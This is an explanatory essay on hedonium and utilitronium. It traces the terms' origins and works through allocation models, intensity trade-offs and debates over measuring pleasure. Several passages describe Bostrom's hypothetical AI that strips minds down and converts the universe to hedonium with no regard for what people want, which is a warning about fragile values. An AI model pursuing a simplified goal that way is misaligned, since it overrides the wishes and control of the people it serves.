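# Hedonium and utilitronium: filling the universe with copies of one optimal pattern

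## What hedonium and utilitronium are, and where the ideas came from

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, mass or other resource. Utilitronium is a more general term for matter arranged to produce the most value per unit of resource, whatever one takes to be valuable. Nobody has made either or knows how to. Philosophers, AI researchers and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to carry life past its biological limits) use the terms when discussing how best to use all the matter and energy that an advanced civilisation could reach. Some of them think most of it should become hedonium. Others think that would be a disaster, and cite it as an example of what a powerful AI might do if its goal were too simple.

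The best-known description is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's book about machines that outthink human beings. Bostrom imagines an AI that has pleasure as its final goal, meaning that it wants pleasure for its own sake and wants everything else only as a means. The AI first makes computronium, which is matter arranged to do the most computation per unit of resource. On this it runs digital minds in states of euphoria. (Bostrom assumes for the example that a running program can feel something.)

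The AI then reduces the resources each mind needs. A mind that exists only to feel pleasure can do without most of what a human mind does, so the AI might keep the reward circuitry and leave out memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (the capacity to plan and control one's own actions). It might simulate each mind coarsely, skipping the finer workings of the neurons. It might store the results of recurring computations in a table and look them up. It might even let many minds share most of their underlying machinery. Each of these changes frees resources for more pleasure. The AI then "tiles" the universe with the result, filling all available space and matter with copies of one pattern.

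In the passage, the AI takes only shortcuts that preserve pleasure as the AI defines it. If that definition is wrong, the AI could remove whatever makes pleasure felt, and its measure of pleasure would not fall.

### How people use the words

Writers use these terms loosely, and some of the differences affect the argument. Wiktionary's *hedonium* defines the word much as above, as matter that produces pleasure or happiness as efficiently as possible. On that reading hedonium is a material, and a thimbleful of it would count. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its encyclopedia entry, *Hedonium*, uses the word for an arrangement of "the universe's resources", which makes hedonium a state of the whole cosmos.

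The entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, defines hedonium in a third way, as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. Unlike the other definitions, this one specifies that the substance is the same throughout and that the minds in it are simple. Both may turn out to be true of the most efficient arrangement, but they are conclusions about engineering and the nature of pleasure that need supporting arguments. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (written before 2014), the British transhumanist philosopher David Pearce wrote that people often assume such matter would be relatively homogeneous, but that this "remains to be shown."

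Orgasmium is another name for hedonium. It was the title of the LessWrong entry until an editor changed it.

Utilitronium is harder to define than hedonium, because "utility" has two meanings. For nineteenth-century utilitarians it meant pleasure or happiness. In modern decision theory it is the number by which an agent ranks outcomes, and it can be high even if nobody feels anything. Pearce moved between the two senses, defining utilitronium in one post as matter optimised for maximum bliss and in another as matter optimised for maximum utility. The EA Forum encyclopedia gives both a narrow use, in which utilitronium is hedonium, and a broader one that covers whatever a utilitarian regards as the ultimate bearer of value, such as the satisfaction of preferences.

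On LessWrong, the broad sense extends even beyond utilitarianism. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. For this AI, utilitronium is paperclips (LessWrong, 2010). In January 2011, contributors argued over whether orgasmium and utilitronium should share an entry. One objected that utilitronium serves its creator's utility and need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium has to feel something. Vladimir Nesov, who had rewritten the utilitronium entry the previous summer, agreed that utility isn't necessarily experienced by anyone. The broad sense is more useful because the narrow one already has its own word.

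According to the same LessWrong entry, no homogeneous organisation of matter will be best for more complex values. If so, only people with simple values have reason to want the universe filled with a single substance. This is an assertion, and much of the dispute about hedonium is over whether it is true.

Dolorium, the counterpart of hedonium, is matter arranged to produce the most pain per unit of resource. It comes up less often, mostly when people ask how much bliss would make up for a given amount of agony.

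### Hedonism, total utilitarianism and maximizers

Bostrom's AI combines several ideas that are separable, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

Hedonism is a theory of welfare, which is how well things go for a being, or how good an experience is for whoever has it. Pummer (2017) defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good for individuals in itself, rather than because of what it leads to, and only pain is bad for them in itself. On this view, friendship, knowledge and achievement contribute to welfare only so far as they bring pleasure or prevent pain. Most opponents of hedonism agree that pleasure is good in itself but deny that it is the only such thing. Philosophers also use "hedonism" for a stronger claim about value in general, that only pleasure makes the world better and only pain makes it worse. The case for hedonium depends on this stronger claim, because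 if beauty or justice had value apart from anyone's welfare, a universe of pure pleasure could lack something valuable even if hedonism were right about welfare.

Comparing a small happy population with a large one requires an axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes from better to worse, which hedonism alone does not provide. Under total utilitarianism, an outcome is better when its total welfare is greater. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 10 each have a total welfare of 100 billion, while a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of one trillion. Total utilitarianism therefore ranks the second world higher, although everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the first. Combined with hedonism, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of all pleasure minus the sum of all pain, whoever feels them and wherever they are.

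A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option scoring highest on a fixed measure. Few people choose this way. Someone who wants money usually wants only enough of it, wants other things too, and may come to want it less. A maximizer has no such stopping point, and would take one more galaxy rather than leave it alone if that raised the score at all. An agent can be a maximizer whether or not its measure is a good one, and the paperclip maximizer has no moral theory. A person who ranks outcomes by total welfare also doesn't have to act as a maximizer. They might keep promises that lower the total, or hold back because they are unsure that the theory is right. Bostrom's AI combines the hedonist's measure with the maximizer's way of choosing, and has the power to act on them.

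That leaves the phrase "per unit of resource". An agent with a limited supply of energy wants the arrangement that yields the most for each joule, which need not be the one that feels best. Imagine a device that produces 100 units of intense pleasure from 50 joules, and a second that produces 5 units of mild pleasure from a single joule. With a thousand joules to spend, the first kind gives 2,000 units in all and the second 5,000. A maximizer of total pleasure builds the second. Knutsson (2017), a critic of this way of talking, makes the point in general terms: hardware that is optimal by hedonistic utilitarian standards produces the largest sum of pleasure, and whether the best way to get it is to pile pleasure up in a few very intense experiences or to spread it over many milder ones is an open question. (Knutsson also doubts that pleasure comes in units that anyone could add up in this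 way.)

Definitions of hedonium also differ in which resource they treat as scarce. In a 2016 passage that Wiktionary quotes, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström defines it by pleasure per unit of mass, while others measure pleasure per joule or per computation. A design that uses little matter might use a lot of energy, so these definitions could describe different substances.

### Where the words came from

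The aim of maximising happiness as a single quantity is much older than the terms "hedonium" and "utilitronium". In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist F. Y. Edgeworth hoped that a "Méchanique Sociale" would one day take its place beside celestial mechanics. He wrote that the movements of souls might be realising "the maximum energy of pleasure", just as material particles obey a principle of maximum energy, but he did not consider rearranging matter to increase pleasure.

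The idea of a block of uniform matter came from the transhumanists, and it began with computation. The Extropians were an American transhumanist group whose email list, founded in 1991, drew thousands of subscribers, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. In November 1998 a reader of the list asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined "computronium". Leitl (1998) did not take the credit, but referred to the physicist Norman Margolus and included a passage in which Margolus predicted that the most powerful computers of the distant future would be crystalline arrays of identical elements. Margolus expected this because identical elements are easier to control, design, build and test, not for any ethical reason.

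The meaning of "computronium" was still unsettled four years later, when another subscriber asked for a definition. *Computronium* (Bradbury, 2002) gives two. Leitl's covers any matter that supports computation, especially artificial substances suited to doing it efficiently. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's is stricter and covers only matter that has been transformed from its natural state into a maximally efficient computer.

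Utilitronium is modeled on computronium, with value in place of computing power. The word was in use by June 2010, when a contributor called PeerInfinity created the LessWrong entry and noted that the idea appeared in some comments on the site but was hard to find by searching. An early draft of the entry included the claim, soon deleted, that for a classical utilitarian, utilitronium would probably be computronium that simulates minds experiencing the highest pleasure a mind can have. Bostrom described broadly the same thing in his book four years later, but with stripped-down minds.

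The entry also linked to a page on the "utilitronium shockwave", the conversion of all matter into utilitronium as fast as possible, spreading outward at nearly the speed of light. Pearce uses the phrase throughout his writing. He describes the shockwave as a wave of von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. They would carry the process across our galaxy and then the surrounding clusters of galaxies, until the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. The contents list on his website, HedWeb, dates his essay on the subject to 2013, three years after the LessWrong page. It is uncertain who coined the phrase, because Pearce's surviving posts are dated only "pre-2014" and he may well have used it before the essay.

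The EA Forum encyclopedia credits the term "hedonium" to Carl Shulman, a researcher who also wrote on *Felicifia*, a utilitarian message board active from late 2006 to the mid-2010s. Its evidence is Shulman's March 2012 essay, "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?", and EA Forum (2021) adds that he also defined "dolorium" there. Wiktionary's earliest quotation for "hedonium", from Bostrom's book, is two years later, which is consistent with the claim. Still, the essay shows only that the word existed by then, and dictionaries often miss first uses in comment threads, so the claim is plausible but unproven. The concept is certainly older than the essay, because LessWrong contributors were arguing about "orgasmium" fourteen months earlier.

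According to Knutsson, Shulman asked how much pleasure the best pleasure-making hardware could produce per joule of energy or per computation, and how much pain the best pain-making hardware could produce from the same. Shulman expected the two rates to be equal, by symmetry. He expressed them in hedons and dolors, units that Rosemarie Tong had already teased utilitarians for adding and subtracting without distress in a 1986 book quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *hedon*. Shulman's essay added a concern with efficiency, which also appears in Bostrom's example when the AI drops every faculty whose benefit doesn't justify the resources it uses.

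### A proposal and a warning

From early on, the idea has been used both as a goal and as an objection to classical utilitarianism. Pearce asked whether a utilitronium shockwave was the ultimate in effective altruism or a *reductio ad absurdum* of classical utilitarianism, an argument that refutes a theory by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. He holds that classical utilitarians are obliged to launch the shockwave, even though it would mean erasing human civilisation and everyone's memories. But Pearce is a negative utilitarian, for whom the moral task is to end suffering, and in 2025 he was still pointing out on HedWeb that his own theory does not require anyone to obliterate a happy civilisation for the sake of more bliss. He wants a future of thinking, responsive minds whose moods range from good to sublime.

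Other people do want hedonium. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) includes an anecdote from Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about someone who said they would press a magic button to turn all of humanity into "homogenous goop optimized for happiness". The moral case for doing so is that it would create a vast amount of bliss that would otherwise never exist. In a 2015 paper on the rights of AIs, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza write that they think we should not kill ourselves to tile the solar system with hedonium, so they reject the simple extension of happiness-maximising theories to such cases.

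AI researchers raise a more practical warning, that an AI programmed to "maximize happiness" might tile the universe with hedonium whether or not anyone wanted that. Critics on LessWrong consider this result undesirable and take that as evidence that human values do not reduce to happiness. Yudkowsky developed this thought into the claim that value is fragile. On page 140 of his book, Bostrom describes a hedonist AI that pursues its goal with no regard for what people might want, but on page 219 he supposes that humanity has agreed to let almost all of the accessible universe become hedonium and has kept the Milky Way for itself.

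## How maximizing value per unit of resource leads to one repeated pattern

Getting the most value from limited matter and energy is an allocation problem, and utilitarians posed versions of it long before anyone imagined digital minds. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), F. Y. Edgeworth asked in 1877 how to divide a fixed amount of stimulus, which depends on a fixed quantity of material resources, among a given set of sentient beings to produce the greatest total happiness. Someone making hedonium can also choose which beings to create, and can create only the kind that produces the most happiness per unit of resource.

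### The budget calculation

Suppose we have R units of a resource to make patterns, where a pattern is any arrangement of matter that has value, such as a digital mind in a state of bliss. Each copy of a pattern has value v and uses c units of the resource. The calculation assumes that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the copies (additivity, which some philosophers reject), that a unit of the resource is equally useful wherever it goes, and that the thousandth copy uses as much of the resource as the first.

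Every unit of resource then produces v/c units of value. A plan that divides the budget R among several patterns produces R times a weighted average of their ratios. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so no plan produces more value than spending the whole budget on the pattern with the highest v/c.

For example, suppose R is 1,000 units of resource. Each copy of pattern A has a value of 10 and uses 2 units, while each copy of pattern B has a value of 100 and uses 25. Using all of R for A makes 500 copies with a total value of 5,000. Using it all for B makes 40 copies with a total value of 4,000, and an even split gives 4,500. One copy of B is worth ten copies of A, but it uses 12.5 times as much resource. Removing two Bs loses 200 units of value and frees 50 units of resource, which is enough to make 25 As worth 250. This swap still adds 50 units of value when only two Bs remain,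 so a maximizer keeps swapping until there are none.

A pattern needs only a small advantage to receive all the resources. If a pattern C has a value of 10.1 and uses 2 units of resource, its value per unit is 1% higher than A's. Using all the resources for C gives 5,050, against 5,000 for A and 5,025 for an even split, so the maximizer makes 500 copies of C and none of A. Someone less exacting might accept the even split, which loses only about half a percent, but the absolute loss grows with the amount of resources. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by the research nonprofit Forethought on how good the long-term future could be, puts the number of galaxies that our descendants could affect at 20 billion, and half a percent of that is 100 million galaxies.

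The essay derives the one-pattern result without assuming that pleasure is what matters. If value grows in proportion to resources, each parcel of resources contributes independently to the value of the world. Some arrangement of resources must then produce the most value per unit, and the best possible future contains as many copies of it as resources allow.

The gap between the best pattern and the rest may also be much wider than 1%. Forethought argues that value per unit of resource probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses of resources are far better than nearly all the others. Part of the evidence is a survey in which people compared the two most intense experiences of their lives. More than half rated the top one at least twice as intense as the second. This is evidence about human brains, which use roughly the same energy in an ecstatic hour as in a dull one, but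 it is weak evidence about how purpose-built designs would compare, so the size of the gap is a guess. If the gap were 1%, a civilisation could give half the universe to the second-best pattern and lose only about 0.5% of all achievable value. If the second-best pattern were a hundred times less efficient, the civilisation would lose nearly half.

Two patterns can also tie. If pattern D has a value of 50 and uses 10 units of resources, its ratio is 5, the same as A's, and any mixture of A and D yields 5,000. An exact tie between unrelated designs would be a coincidence, but variants of one design might tie. If a blissful mind could see either blue or green with the same pleasure and the same resource use, the winner would be a family of patterns. The tie would break if designing each pattern took a one-off amount of resources. If every design takes 100 units, making A alone leaves 900 for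 copies and yields 4,500, while making both A and D leaves 800 and yields 4,000. With an astronomical budget, the resources used for design would be trivial, so they would settle only ties and very near ties.

Leftover resources cause small exceptions. Suppose instead that each A uses 7 units and has a value of 35, while each B uses 5 units and has a value of 20. A still has the better ratio, 5 against 4. But with only 10 units, the best plan is to make two Bs, worth 40 in total, because a single A is worth 35 and leaves 3 units unused. With 1,000 units, the best plan is 142 As and one B. As the budget grows, the share of resources used for Bs approaches zero.

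In *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill states the result in a way that allows for these exceptions. He writes that, on total utilitarianism, a population made up only of identical replicas of "a small number of beings" is at least as good as any other that could be created with the same resources. MacAskill considers this a serious problem for the theory. He also thinks digital minds could make it a practical problem, because a civilisation could search through many designs for unusually efficient minds and then run as many exact copies of the best one as it liked. Perfect copying also makes it plausible that each copy would need the same amount of resources.

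The assumption that resources are interchangeable is less secure. Suppose matter and energy are both scarce, with 1,000 units of each. Pattern P has a value of 10 and needs 1 unit of energy and 4 of matter. Pattern Q has a value of 11 and needs 4 units of energy and 1 of matter. A universe of only P runs out of matter after 250 copies and yields 2,500, while a universe of only Q runs out of energy after 250 copies and yields 2,750. Making 200 copies of each uses up both supplies exactly and yields 4,200. If engineers could convert either resource into the other, one for one, the two supplies would form a single pool of 2,000 units. Each copy of either pattern would use 5 units, so Q alone would yield the most, 4,400.

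If the total value is the sum of the values of the copies, and every copy of a given pattern uses the same amount of each resource, a best plan needs no more kinds of pattern than there are scarce resources. This is a standard result in linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing a sum under fixed limits. A shortage of several resources could therefore produce a few patterns side by side, but little variety. The maximizer could even arrange the 200 Ps and 200 Qs as 200 identical pairs, and the universe would again consist of one repeated unit.

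### How intense the winning experience would be

The calculation so far starts from a fixed list of patterns, but a designer could also choose how intense to make each experience. Suppose an experience with u units of welfare requires F + au² units of resource. F is the amount every experience requires regardless of its intensity, and au² is the additional amount required for intensity, which quadruples when u doubles.

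Welfare per unit of resource is then u/(F + au²), where F is the fixed amount of resources each experience needs and au² is the amount its intensity adds. When u is low, most of the resources used are fixed, so a stronger experience spreads them over more welfare. Once u is high, making an experience even stronger uses more resources than getting the same additional welfare by starting a new one. The derivative of the ratio is zero when F and au² are equal, so the ratio peaks at u = √(F/a).

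With F = 100 and a = 1, the best intensity is 10, and an experience at that intensity uses 200 units of resources. A single experience at intensity 100 uses 10,100 units. At intensity 10, the same resources would produce about 505 units of welfare, about five times as much. The table compares several intensities using 10,100 units of resources, allowing fractions of an experience.

| Welfare of each experience | Cost of each | Total welfare from 10,100 units |
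|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 |
| 5 | 125 | 404 |
| 10 | 200 | 505 |
| 20 | 500 | 404 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 100 |

On these figures a barely pleasant experience is exactly as wasteful as an ecstatic one.

Bostrom's hedonist AI lets many minds share most of their underlying machinery, which lowers F, the fixed amount of resources each one needs. If sharing cut F from 100 to 4, the best intensity would fall from 10 to 2, and the resources used by each experience would fall from 200 to 8. The same 10,100 units of resource would then yield 2,525 units of welfare instead of 505, but each experience would be only a fifth as strong. If F were 0, there would be no best intensity. Welfare per unit of resource would be 1/(au), which rises without limit as u shrinks, so the maximizer could always do better with more and fainter pleasures.

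Economists have long known a version of this result from the theory of population. In *Birth and Death*, an Oxford lecture, Dasgupta noted that Henry Sidgwick's classical utilitarianism favours large populations with low living standards when the economy is finite. The stronger the aversion to income inequality, the lower the best living standard. In such models, aversion to inequality usually means that extra income adds less and less to welfare as people get richer, so high welfare takes a lot of income. Stronger aversion corresponds to a larger a in the formula above, and raising a from 1 to 4 halves the best intensity, from 10 to 5. The best intensity rises when keeping anyone alive at all takes more resources. With F = 10,000 and a = 1, it is 100.

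The exponent matters even more than F or a, and nobody knows what it is. If the resources needed for intensity grew with u to the power 1.1 instead of 2, and F and a stayed at 100 and 1, the best intensity would be about 534. If they grew in proportion to u, the ratio of value to resources would keep rising with intensity, and the maximizer would make every experience as strong as physics permits. So we don't yet have good reason to be confident that hedonium would be ecstatic, or that it would be bland.

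The best pattern also depends on the axiology. Forethought points out that the total view may favour vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare, while critical-level views could favour fewer beings with higher welfare. On a critical-level view, a being makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, and only by the excess. With a threshold of 10 in the example above, the best intensity rises from 10 to about 24, but all the experiences are still identical.

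### Trammell's potatium

*The potatium shockwave*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2019), considers robots that would spread hedonium through space. According to an AI-generated abstract in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, Trammell argued that the costs of creating experiences are convex, meaning that each further improvement takes more resources than the last. Robots maximising total welfare would therefore fill space with mediocre experiences rather than fully optimise each planet. The title is presumably a play on "muzak and potatoes", Derek Parfit's phrase for a life barely worth living.

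The formula from the last example gives a simple model. Suppose the robots need 100 units of effort to reach a planet and another u² units to bring it up to a welfare of u. With a million units of effort and an endless supply of planets, they should settle 5,000 planets and bring each to a welfare of 10, for a total of 50,000. Raising a planet above 10 would add less welfare than spending the same effort on new planets.

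According to the abstract, however, the robots would generally bring planets to higher levels over a finite period, because expanding through space has diminishing returns. One reason might be that a planet settled shortly before the end has little time to produce welfare, so late effort does more good on planets already producing it. A shortage of planets has a similar effect. If the robots in the model could reach only 100 planets, they would have 10,000 units of effort per planet, enough to raise each one to a welfare of about 99.5.

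The reachable universe is finite, so the qualification may matter more than the main conclusion. The robots could also spread as fast as possible at first, then return to improve each planet when there was nowhere new to go. By then matter and energy would be scarcer than effort, and the best intensity of experience would depend on how much of them bliss requires. Trammell's argument therefore gives a much stronger reason to expect mediocre experiences during the expansion than afterwards.

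Even if each added unit of intensity takes more resources than the last, that alone doesn't lead to the "mix of mediocre experiences" described in the abstract. Under this condition, evening out the intensities saves resources. With F = 100 and a = 1, two experiences at intensity 10 use 400 units of resources in total, while one at 5 and one at 15 provide the same 20 units of welfare but use 450. If Trammell's robots did produce a mix, it would have to come from something else, such as differences between the planets.

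### When extra copies cost more

A mixture does follow if each further copy of a particular pattern uses more resources than the last. In the example of patterns A and B with a budget of 1,000 units, suppose A depends on a rare material, so that its first copy uses 2 units and each later copy uses 0.005 more than the one before. B still uses 25 units per copy. A yields more value per unit at first, but by about the hundredth copy it uses 2.5 units and yields a value of 4 per unit, the same as B. The maximizer then stops making A, having used about 225 units, and uses the other 775 to make 31 copies of B. The total value is 4,100, compared with 4,000 for B alone and only about 3,480 for A alone.

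If each additional copy of a pattern takes more resources than the last, the maximizer compares how much value the next unit of resource would produce in each pattern and allocates resources until those amounts are equal. If the resources needed per copy rose steeply enough for many patterns, the best universe would contain many patterns.

However, a rise in the resources needed per copy can change which pattern is best only if it affects some patterns more than others. If energy becomes harder to collect as the nearest stars run down, every pattern that runs on energy becomes harder to run in the same proportion, and the one with the best ratio of value to resources keeps its lead. Even where a pattern depends on something rare, a good engineer would look for a substitute. Software is especially unlikely to need more resources per copy as the copies multiply, because the same program can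 run on any suitable computer and has to be designed only once.

Replacing old copies also uses up resources. Suppose a civilisation has put 1,000 units of resource into A, for a value of 5,000, and then discovers C, which produces 1% more value per unit. If converting the old copies would waste 5% of the resources, it would leave 950 units and a value of about 4,800, so the civilisation should keep the old copies and use C only in new territory. A civilisation that kept making small discoveries as it spread could end up with older patterns near its origin and newer ones further out. A large enough improvement would still justify rebuilding everything.

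### How large the repeated unit would be

The calculation works only if the copies don't affect one another's value or resource use. If minds do affect one another, the whole interacting group has to be treated as one pattern, so the repeated pattern can contain more than one mind.

Suppose each A-mind gains 2 units of pleasure from each companion, up to four companions, and needs 0.2 units of resource to keep track of each. A mind on its own has a value of 10 and uses 2 units of resource, a ratio of 5. In a group of five, each mind has a value of 18 and uses 2.8 units, so the group has a value of 90 and uses 14 units, a ratio of about 6.4. In a group of six, each mind uses resources to track a fifth companion but gains no pleasure from it, and the ratio drops to 6. The maximizer would therefore tile the universe with groups of five. If the minds enjoyed one another only when they were different,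 the maximizer would put five different minds in each group and still repeat the same group everywhere.

Forethought leaves open how large the repeated pattern would be. The most efficient arrangement might be a planet with a history lasting epochs, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Repeating either would make the universe uniform, but someone who dislikes the idea of endless tiny computers might mind endless planets much less.

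How large each mind should be is a separate question, which *Totalism, animals and the repugnant conclusion* raises for kinds of creatures that already exist. Small animals need far fewer resources than humans, so the same resources could support a much larger population of them. The paper also considers whether only humans can enjoy the higher pleasures, which would count in favour of larger minds. Choosing smaller animals increases total welfare only if welfare per animal falls more slowly with size than the resources each one needs.

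Trammell returned to this issue in *Experience size* (2024), where he argued that experiences differ in size as well as intensity. For example, two aching arms are worse than one, even if neither hurts more than the single arm did. His main test case is surgery that cuts the nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, which seems to leave two separate streams of experience. Bob Fischer of the research group Rethink Priorities holds that each stream has nearly the whole brain's capacity for pleasure and pain. On Trammell's illustrative figures, an ice bath would then be 1.98 times as bad for the two streams together as for an intact brain. Trammell thinks that each stream's experience is about half the size of the intact brain's, so the ice bath would be 0.99 times as bad.

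The best design for hedonium depends heavily on who is right and on how far the answer applies beyond this case. A designer with a million neurons could build one large mind or 10,000 small minds of 100 neurons each. If a mind's welfare grew with the square root of its neuron count, the large mind would have 1,000 units of welfare and the small minds would have 100,000 in total, a hundred times as much. If welfare grew with the neuron count to the power of 1.5, the large mind would have a billion units and the small minds would have ten million in total, a hundredth as much.

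Trammell leans towards the view that larger minds have more than proportionally greater welfare. He finds it suspicious that splitting a brain into smaller ones would keep increasing total welfare until the pieces became too small to work, when the total would drop to nothing. But he grants that people may care less about insects because insects are unlike them. The sudden drop also would not stop a maximizer, who would look for the smallest mind that still worked and make as many of those as possible. A commenter on the post raised a different doubt, that the unpleasantness of pain may not be spread across the field of sensation. If the same is true of pleasure, a larger field would use more resources without adding any pleasure.

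If returns to size kept increasing without limit, the best use of the whole budget would be one enormous mind rather than many copies of a smaller one. The speed of light makes such returns unlikely. A signal takes around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a mind of that size could hardly have a thought involving all its parts in less time. At some smaller size, the delays would presumably cancel out the gains from further growth, and the maximizer would do better to start another copy.

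## Whether pleasure per joule can be measured, and whether copies add value

Ranking patterns by value per unit of resource assumes that the pleasure in each one can be measured, that the top-ranked pattern feels something, and that a second copy adds to the total pleasure. Philosophers and AI researchers have questioned all three assumptions, and settling one doesn't settle the others.

### Hedons, fearons and pridons

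In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman used H for the most hedons a joule could produce and D for the most dolors. By default, he expected H = D "by symmetry".

The worst pains people experience seem stronger than the best pleasures, which seems to count against symmetry between the two. Shulman explained this difference by evolution. An animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains from a single sexual act, so natural selection may have made the pain of a deadly injury stronger than the pleasure of orgasm. An engineer designing a mind from scratch would have no reason to copy the imbalance. Shulman also thought pleasure and pain were symmetrical when judged by the choices agents make and by the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved.

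Knutsson replied in 2017 that nobody can assess the claim without knowing what a hedon is. It makes no sense to ask whether a joule produces as many units of fear ("fearons") as units of pride ("pridons") until someone defines the size of both units. Counting neurons doesn't help, because we would have to compare the neurons involved in equal quantities of pleasure and pain, and we don't know when the quantities are equal. Inferring the quantities from people's choices has a similar problem. If someone will accept a minute of electric shocks in return for ten minutes of massage, the shocks may be ten times as intense as the massage, or the person may mind pain more than they value pleasure.

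One of the main proposals in the academic literature is to measure pleasure in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure that someone can detect. Knutsson thinks this unit is vague even for humans, more so for fish, and worse still for hardware that nobody has designed. The unit would also be easy to exploit. Two minds could have the same range of pleasure, from neutral to blissful, but one might distinguish 10 grades within it and the other 1,000. At the top of the range, the second mind would have a hundred times as many units of pleasure, although its bliss may feel no better. Knutsson suspects that many of us would think a machine built to maximise such units had cheated.

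Even someone who creates only pleasure needs more than a ranking of pleasures. In the budget example, pattern A had a value of 10 and used 2 units of resource, while B had a value of 100 and used 25, so A had the higher value per unit, at 5 compared with 4. If the scale's zero was in the wrong place and every value was 5 too high, A's value is really 5, or 2.5 per unit, and B's is 95, or 3.8 per unit. B now has the higher value per unit, although the difference in pleasure between the two patterns hasn't changed. A maximizer therefore needs to know exactly where an experience changes from unpleasant to pleasant.

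Pleasure per joule also depends on whether an experience's objective or felt duration matters, a question included in the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda*. Suppose a computer uses the same energy to produce one felt second of bliss whether it takes a second or, at a slower clock speed, an hour. The two runs are equally good if felt duration matters, but if objective duration matters, the slow run yields 3,600 times as much pleasure per joule, and the best hedonium would run as slowly as possible.

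Pleasure may still have a quantity, even if nobody has found the right unit. A rough measure would be enough to pick out a pattern that was a thousand times better than its rivals on every plausible scale, but not to choose between patterns that differed by 1%.

### Dolorium and the symmetry of pleasure and pain

Shulman wanted to distinguish traditional utilitarians from "negative-biased" ones by the trades they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson objects that these trades don't separate disagreements about values from disagreements about how much pleasure or pain a joule can produce. Two people might each accept a joule spent on dolorium only if at least ten joules went into hedonium. One thinks that a joule produces as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium (H equals D), but that a unit of pain matters ten times as much as a unit of pleasure. The other gives the two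 units equal weight but thinks that D is ten times H. They would make the same trades, but only the first has a negative-leaning morality.

Magnus Vinding, who argues that reducing suffering should take priority, answered Shulman in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022). He asks what justifies the words "by symmetry" and finds no defence of them in Shulman's essay. On some Epicurean views, the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If so, an untroubled mind is already as well off as a mind can be, and H is zero however good the engineering, while D is not.

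Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. This view suits Shulman better. It would put pleasure and pain on a common scale, but that scale could still be asymmetrical. Temperature, for example, is a single dimension with an absolute minimum but no matching maximum.

Vinding's main objection is moral. He argues that even if the best pleasure were exactly as intense as the worst pain, it wouldn't follow that the pleasure could make up for the pain. Shulman had written that much more intense pleasures could combine with great pains to be "satisfying on balance". Vinding points out that some beings in extreme pain declare that nothing could compensate for it, so calling the combination satisfying overrides their own judgement. A classical utilitarian could answer that someone in agony is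 badly placed to judge a bliss they aren't feeling. The same doubt applies to someone in bliss who judges that the agony was worth it.

D matters only if a civilisation trying to make hedonium might make dolorium instead. If D were a hundred times H, a project with a 99% chance of producing hedonium and a 1% chance of producing dolorium would do slightly more harm than good in expectation, even for someone who gave pleasure and pain equal weight. Knutsson adds that Shulman's rates leave out the work of designing and building the hardware, and that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make.

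### Whether a stripped-down process would feel anything

In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015) starts from the simplest hedonium imaginable, a short program with a counter labelled "My_happiness", set as high as it will go, that endlessly repeats a sentence saying it is in bliss. He points out that if English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the program would go from describing perfect bliss to describing perfect misery without any change in what it did. Its labels refer to nothing outside the program, so they are no evidence that it is happy.

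Armstrong holds that symbols have meaning when they correspond closely enough to reality. One test is to scramble all the labels and see whether an outsider could still work out what each part of the program was. If a blissful mind is supposed to be enjoying a happy memory, the program has to store, retrieve and use memories, so that the outsider would have to conclude that this part was memory even if it were labelled "spatula". The program also has to do this on every run. A pointer to a memory module stored elsewhere isn't enough, because someone could replace the module and change what the program was about without changing the program itself.

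If Armstrong is right, the hedonist AI in *Superintelligence* could drop memory or look up results in a table and thereby lose whatever makes its minds happy.

Armstrong thinks exact repetition makes matters worse. A mind's expectations should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, but if the same program is run repeatedly, each expectation has the same outcome every time. And a mind that cares about being able to explore its surroundings can't do so in a universe packed with copies of itself. He would probably accept a future full of varied agents who chose, explored and were extremely happy, but he doubts "hedonium" is the best name for it.

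The point about expectations is weaker than the point about memory. A designer could give each copy ten expectations and make eight of them come true, so that every copy contained both success and surprise.

When Armstrong published the essay, readers objected that meaning and feeling may be separate, so a process might understand nothing and still feel good. One added that if pleasure does need a lot of mental machinery, this only limits how densely anyone could pack it. If Armstrong's requirements multiplied the resources each mind needs by a thousand, the same total resources would make a thousandth as many minds, but a maximizer would still pick the best design that met the requirements and repeat it. The same reader guessed that an animal-level mind might be enough. Armstrong replied that the minimum should be above the human level, because a mind also needs a sufficiently complex environment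 to interact with.

The reply rebuts the claim that hedonium is impossible, but the designer still doesn't know which parts are safe to remove, and scientists disagree enormously about that. Albantakis (2025) discusses the "small network argument" in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. A few interacting neurons can often implement the mechanism that, according to a theory, produces consciousness, so its supporters must either accept that very simple systems are conscious or add further conditions.

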